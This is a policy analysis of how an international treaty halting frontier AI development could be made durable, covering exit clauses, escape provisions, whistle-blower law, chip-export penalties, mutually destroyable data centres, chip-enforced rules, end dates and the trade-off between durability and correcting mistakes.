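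A different bias could make restraint look rarer than it is, because technologies that nobody built leave historians fewer records than weapons that countries did build. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons meant to spread radioactive dust, even though attempts to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton nuclear bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. People who assume that states always build whatever might give them an advantage tend to forget these cases, or to decide afterwards that the technology could never have worked.

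It is hard to know how many abandoned or delayed technologies were really cases of restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and dangerous, and long-range missiles made them unnecessary. In many of the other cases, the technology was delayed in only one or two countries, which would not be enough for an AI halt. Abandoned weapons also tended to need years of expensive work before they were of any use, whereas companies can sell each improvement in AI as they make it. These cases are a reason to doubt that an AI race is inevitable, but few of them show states holding back something profitable for decades while their rivals could still build it.

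## Treaty terms that change the incentive to leave

Most of the longest-lasting treaties required their members to give up little. An AI halt would require far more, so its drafters would need terms that make compliance in members' interest. They could try to raise the payoff from mutual compliance (C), lower the payoff from cheating (T), or make a collapse into a race (R) less dangerous.

### How long the treaty runs

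Governments often avoid permanent commitments on security. According to Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that about half of security treaties run for a limited term, five years on average. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos explains that when governments sign a treaty, they may not know which of them will gain most from it. A limited term lets them find out and then renegotiate.

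Suppose two states each expect benefits worth 3 a year from a treaty and 2.5 without one. After ten years, one is getting 4 and the other only 2. The second state would now gain by leaving, even though the two together get 6 with the treaty and 5 without it. If the treaty is about to expire, that state can demand an even split as a condition of renewing, which would give each state 3.

Koremenos adds that renegotiation is less useful when results vary for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Ten years into a halt, a government might blame the treaty for slow growth that its own policies caused.

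The NPT is Koremenos's main case. The first American and Soviet drafts had no end date, and Onderco writes that American officials expected regular review conferences to satisfy countries that objected. America's European allies were not satisfied. West Germany worried about its industry, and Italy's negotiator warned that an "iron corset" imposed on future generations might burst. Italy wanted renewable terms with an easy exit after each one, but the Soviet Union refused. The negotiators settled on 25 years, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent. By then the United States had reassured its allies with military aid and promises of protection.

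*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version of the MIRI researchers' draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has unlimited duration and a review conference every three years, much the same combination that the allies rejected.

### What it costs to leave

Under this draft, a member could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would hand over or disable every large cluster of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards, other states could still sabotage or bomb any project they believed was aimed at superintelligence.

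Treaty terms that require a departing government to give up its chips make a lawful exit nearly worthless to a government that wants to race. They are also bad for a government that wants to leave because it thinks its rival is cheating, since it would lose its chips while the rival kept working on AI. In either case, the government would do better to break the treaty than to use the exit clause.

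The clause could still be useful as a warning. North Korea left the NPT with its reactor and spent fuel intact, and other governments disagreed about whether it had the right to leave. Under MIRI's terms, a state that announced its exit and kept its chips would plainly be in breach, and the others could respond at once.

Notice periods work best when the departing state keeps to the treaty until they end. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a halt, but less than six after two years. If it then gave a year's notice and kept the rules until the year ended, its rivals would have time to prepare, but if it started work on the day it gave notice, it could overtake them before its exit took effect.

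### Temporary escapes

Trade agreements often let a government temporarily suspend a promise. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model these escape clauses and find that they make agreements easier to reach and more durable. A government under unusual political pressure accepts an agreed penalty, breaks the rule for a while and then complies again.

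For example, the treaty's future might be worth 10 to a government, and a crisis might make breaking the rules this year worth 12. Without an escape clause, the government breaks the rules and ends the treaty, for a net gain of 2. If it can buy an exemption for 5, it gains 7 and the treaty survives. If an exemption cost 0.5, the government would buy one for trivial reasons. If it cost 15, the government would break the rules and end the treaty instead.

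In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (2005) consider governments that know more about the pressure they face than their partners do. Such a government can exaggerate that pressure, but having to give something up in return discourages it from doing so.

A halt could allow supervised exceptions to its main rule, but an unsupervised exemption would be unsafe because a year of unrestricted research might be enough for a breakout. In MIRI's tentative draft, two-thirds of the Executive Council can permit larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars. Such exceptions would relieve some of the pressure to leave the treaty while keeping inspections in place. They would also give more engineers experience of large training runs, and each exception would make the next one harder to refuse.

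### Laws that bind successors

The same draft would require each member to pass laws against banned research and assign a national agency to enforce them. Members would also have to protect whistle-blowers, offer them asylum and cancel any secrecy agreement that would silence them.

If breaking the treaty is a crime under domestic law, a new leader who wanted to cheat would need officials and scientists willing to commit crimes. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 18%. If legal protection for whistle-blowers raises each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance that somebody reports it rises to 63%. The higher risk of exposure makes cheating less attractive, although a government that ignores its treaty obligations may also ignore its promises to whistle-blowers.

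Domestic law can also make an open exit harder. American presidents have often withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, but in December 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO unless two-thirds of the Senate approves or Congress passes a law allowing it. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way, though nobody has tested the NATO law in court. A president who couldn't leave a treaty could also still neglect to enforce it. Chinese law would do less to restrain a future leader, because the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the courts.

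Domestic institutions are a weak point of Plan A. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan gives each country the other's strengths, with the United States acquiring China's command over industry and China becoming as open to auditors as the United States. Outside experts can give a government agency knowledge it lacks, but not legal authority.

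Plan A's most ambitious way of binding successors is to give AI control of some state powers, such as the use of nuclear weapons. As Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten, governments would do this only once they were very certain that their AI systems were aligned, perhaps around 2040. Human leaders would still decide policy, but the AI would refuse to help a leader attempt a coup or an unprovoked nuclear strike. This could make a later agreement extremely durable, but it can't protect the treaty in the years before governments trust such systems. If their confidence turned out to be mistaken, they might be unable to take the powers back.

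### Rewards for members and penalties for outsiders

Sharing the benefits of AI would raise the payoff from complying. In Aarne and Petrie's worked example, a state cheats if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74%. If shared benefits made compliance worth 1.2 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 89%.

Alexander expects countries other than the United States and China to accept Plan A's rules in exchange for access to AI, a share of the wealth it creates and data centres on their own territory. Data centres are a riskier reward than money or remote access, because the host could seize them. No reward would deter a government from leaving if it expected to win outright, since it could then take whatever it wanted.

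The Montreal Protocol combined rewards with penalties. It banned members from trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later from importing products containing CFCs from those countries. In 1990 members also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs of switching to substitutes.

The economist Scott Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions changed countries' incentives to join. Without them, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and exported to its members, which would have given every country a reason to stay out. The restrictions cut outsiders off from members' markets, and that loss grew each time another country joined.

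If a country gains 2 by staying out of a treaty and loses 0.05 for each member that bans trade with it, it does better to join once more than 40 others have. The Montreal Protocol, which included such bans, could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it, so the first to join did not risk acting alone. Barrett thinks the threat of bans was credible because they kept production from moving to non-members, so members would gain by imposing them. Nearly every country joined, so members seldom had to use the bans.

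MIRI's tentative draft has a similar rule for chips. Only members could own or run AI chips capable of dangerous work, and officials would normally refuse sales of AI chips to anyone else. They would also be slower to approve sales of chip-making equipment to a member that seemed likely to leave. As with CFCs, members would have their own reason to enforce the ban, because every chip they withheld would make a dangerous project abroad less likely.

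The penalty would work well against countries that import their chips, but not against the United States and China, the two countries most likely to achieve a breakout, because both already have large stocks and their own chip industries. Exporters would also lose sales, whereas several CFC manufacturers expected to profit from substitutes. Forethought notes that Nvidia has successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips. A ban lasting decades would have to survive such lobbying under every administration.

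### Making progress reversible

Plan A lets countries keep building data centres, so a race after it failed could be much faster than one today. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes the plan's safeguard against this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). If the deal collapsed, the signatories would destroy the computing capacity they had built since signing it, leaving them with roughly what they had before.

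Under the plan, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily reach them, and China puts its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them encrypted messages. If one country cheats, the other stops sending messages and destroys the cheater's data centres, and the cheater then does the same in return. The data centres are in third countries so that each side can do this without attacking the other's homeland.

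The arrangement lowers the payoff from cheating and makes a failed treaty less dangerous if the victim carries out the threat. Forethought points out that China might do better not to carry it out. Each country also keeps a reserve of stored chips that its rival can't reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. The table gives the shares Forethought reports from the plan.

| | Share of the world's compute in 2040 | Share of the reserve chips |
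|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Other countries | 45% | 12% |

If the United States cheated, China would start with more than half as much compute as the United States, but carrying out its threat to destroy the data centres would leave it with a tenth as much. An American threat to do the same if China cheated would be more credible, because it would restore the American lead. But the chance to regain that lead would also give a future American government a reason to accuse China falsely.

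Forethought sees other problems. The cheat could copy its AI models and algorithms elsewhere before it lost its data centres. It could also use surviving factories and robots to rebuild quickly, so the victim would have to destroy those too, which by the late 2030s might mean destroying most of the physical economy. A third AI power would complicate matters. If Europe placed some of its data centres within China's reach and some within the United States' reach, China and the United States would each have to trust the other to destroy its share, and Europe and China could race together against the United States.

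The host countries would also gain leverage. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, and either government might press it to seize American property or allow that property to be used for spying.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that a government might use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by crippling both economies. An unstable president might act on impulse. Radar can show that a rival has launched missiles, but experts might disagree about whether a rival had begun a dangerous AI project. The essay also objects that Plan A has no agreed procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario's example, the two presidents shout and bargain over a new training method until both agree to ban it.

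One of Plan A's supporters replied to the essay that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and asked for better suggestions. MIRI's tentative draft is more specific, giving an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the Executive Council can order more monitoring or call for sanctions. But this process could be too slow under Plan A if the computing power built up by 2040 allowed a breakout in less than a day.

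Forethought suggests that governments could remove the temptation to hesitate by letting reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. But a false alarm would then destroy much of the world economy. If the chance of one were 1% each year, the chance over a ten-year deal would be about 10%.

### Rules built into chips

A treaty could also rely on the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie compare chips that only report what they are doing with chips that block forbidden work.

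If the chips only report cheating, rivals can respond immediately, but the treaty can also collapse very quickly, with both sides turning large stocks of unrestricted chips to dangerous research at once.

Chips that block forbidden work slow defection, since no state can change the chips' rules alone. A state that wanted to leave would have to manufacture new chips without the controls, which would give the others time to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest that members could also divide the supply chain so that none could make advanced chips independently.

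But the head start from getting round the chip controls could give a state reason to search for a flaw in them. Suppose that complying is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5, a race has a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a secret search has a 10% chance of finding a flaw. If a state that finds a flaw has a 95% chance of winning, using the flaw is worth 1.28. When failed searches go unnoticed, searching is worth 0.1 × 1.28 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.03, so a state gains by searching if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.03. If failed searches were always discovered and led to an even race, searching would be worth only 0.74. Inspectors would therefore have to look for people studying how to break the chips, as well as for forbidden training runs.

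Aarne and Petrie think reporting alone would probably be more stable, unless a cheat could win within hours, which they don't find plausible at present. If Forethought is right about how fast a breakout could be in the later years of Plan A, that exception might apply then.

Governments would also need a way to update the rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a few major states must all sign each update. Every update expires after perhaps three months, and a chip without a current one locks. The expiry dates prevent a state from keeping old, looser rules on some of its chips, but they also let any signatory threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update. A government that had secretly freed its own chips could refuse and shut down only the others'.

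The signatories could reduce this risk by allowing a majority to extend the old rules. With three signatories, two could then act together against the third. If any one of them could grant an extension, a government might agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

The treaty's default when signatories disagree determines who controls it. If the old rules continue, everyone must agree before they can become stricter, so the government least worried about AI sets the limit. If the chips lock, the most worried government can stop everything. Aarne and Petrie think such a veto might be justified for chips used in AI research, as long as chips that serve the public keep working under basic rules. But they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of advanced research indefinitely.

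Another option is a ratchet, a set of rules that can only become looser. After a serious accident, governments might block all large computations and then permit safe kinds one by one. Buyers could accept chips that enforce these rules without fearing that a later update would restrict them further. But nobody could tighten the rules as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after four years a run at the permitted limit would achieve what takes 81 times as much computation today. Users could also refuse updates that repaired security flaws.

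### A planned end to the halt

Alexander wants signatories to finish their work under the treaty within a decade or two, partly because a longer deal would probably collapse. He also points to dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The cumulative risk from these grows the longer a halt lasts, while the risk from AI itself falls as safety research continues. Alexander estimates that waiting will become more dangerous than resuming development in decades rather than centuries.

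However, a known end date weakens the threat of retaliation. In the earlier example based on Gan's payoffs, cheating is worth 3.2 a year, complying 2.5 and racing 1.0. If inspectors take two years to find a minor breach, cheating becomes worthwhile about three years before the treaty expires, because too little time would remain for punishment to outweigh the gain. Governments that expect cheating in those last three years have less to lose by cheating in the three before, and the same reasoning can extend back to the treaty's first year.

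A chance of renewal can prevent this. In this example, if a breach would be discovered just as the treaty came up for a ten-year renewal, a 10% chance of renewal is enough to make complying worthwhile. It doesn't deter a breakout, because a state that has already won has no use for renewal.

Governments could also prepare for the treaty's end without breaking any rules. They could build power stations, train engineers on permitted models and design chips on paper, each hoping to be ahead on the first day after it. Plan A would have both countries raise the ceiling on capability at the same rate, under inspection, to avoid a sudden start. This works only if the treaty is still functioning well when the temptation to cheat is highest.

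Scher and colleagues would instead keep the halt until superintelligence can be built safely. Without an end date, governments have less to prepare for. But somebody has to decide when the condition has been met, and a state that expected to win the race afterward would want that decision made early.

Negotiators must also choose what happens if members can't agree on whether to extend the treaty. New START allowed no second extension (Center for a New American Security, 2025), so its limits lapsed without anyone having to end them. Before the NPT became permanent, some members proposed rolling extensions. The "green light" version would have let the treaty lapse unless members voted to continue it, while the "red light" version would have continued it unless they voted to stop. A red-light rule would keep a halt in place during a deadlock, but a green-light rule would make it easier to end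 a halt that is no longer needed.

### Durability and correction

Terms that make a treaty harder to leave also make its mistakes harder to correct. Suppose that a lasting halt is worth 10 if it is necessary and −5 if it isn't, because of lost medicines and wealth. Strict exit terms give the halt an 80% chance of lasting whether or not it is necessary. Looser terms give it a 50% chance if it is necessary and 10% if it isn't, because members leave once they discover the mistake. Strict terms are then better if the halt is more than 54% likely to be necessary. If a necessary halt is worth 100, that threshold falls to about 10%. People who expect superintelligence to cause extinction therefore have good reason to accept terms that others would find reckless.

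Durable terms can also entrench whoever is powerful when the treaty begins. Many non-aligned countries opposed making the NPT permanent in 1995 because they wanted to keep pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how the American delegation outmanoeuvred its opponents. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons, and the other members can no longer use the treaty's expiry as leverage.

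The countries enforcing an AI halt could abuse their power. A majority could write chip rules that slowed the hardware used mainly by one country, and monitoring could spread from treaty enforcement to ordinary surveillance. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A's guarantee that AI companies will not keep users' data covers only a small part of the world's compute, and that the plan has no way to make governments honour even that guarantee. A reader added that the states running any such plan could choose a version that gave them more power. Plan A's defenders replied that surveillance would probably be worse in a race, and that the plan could still work if much more AI use were private.

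Scher and colleagues also accept that their agreement would create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the risk by exempting personal devices and guaranteeing everyone a minimum amount of computation that no later rule could take away. Such guarantees would protect dissidents and small companies, but they would become more dangerous as better algorithms let people do more with the same computation.

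MIRI's two draft treaties differ on who can correct mistakes. Under the tentative draft, a majority of a 15-member council can change the limits on training, though any country in the treaty can block a change to the treaty's purpose. The United States and China could therefore be bound by limits that both had voted against. Scher and colleagues' draft gives each of them a veto, which would make both more willing to join but would also let either one block a correction that every other country thought urgent.
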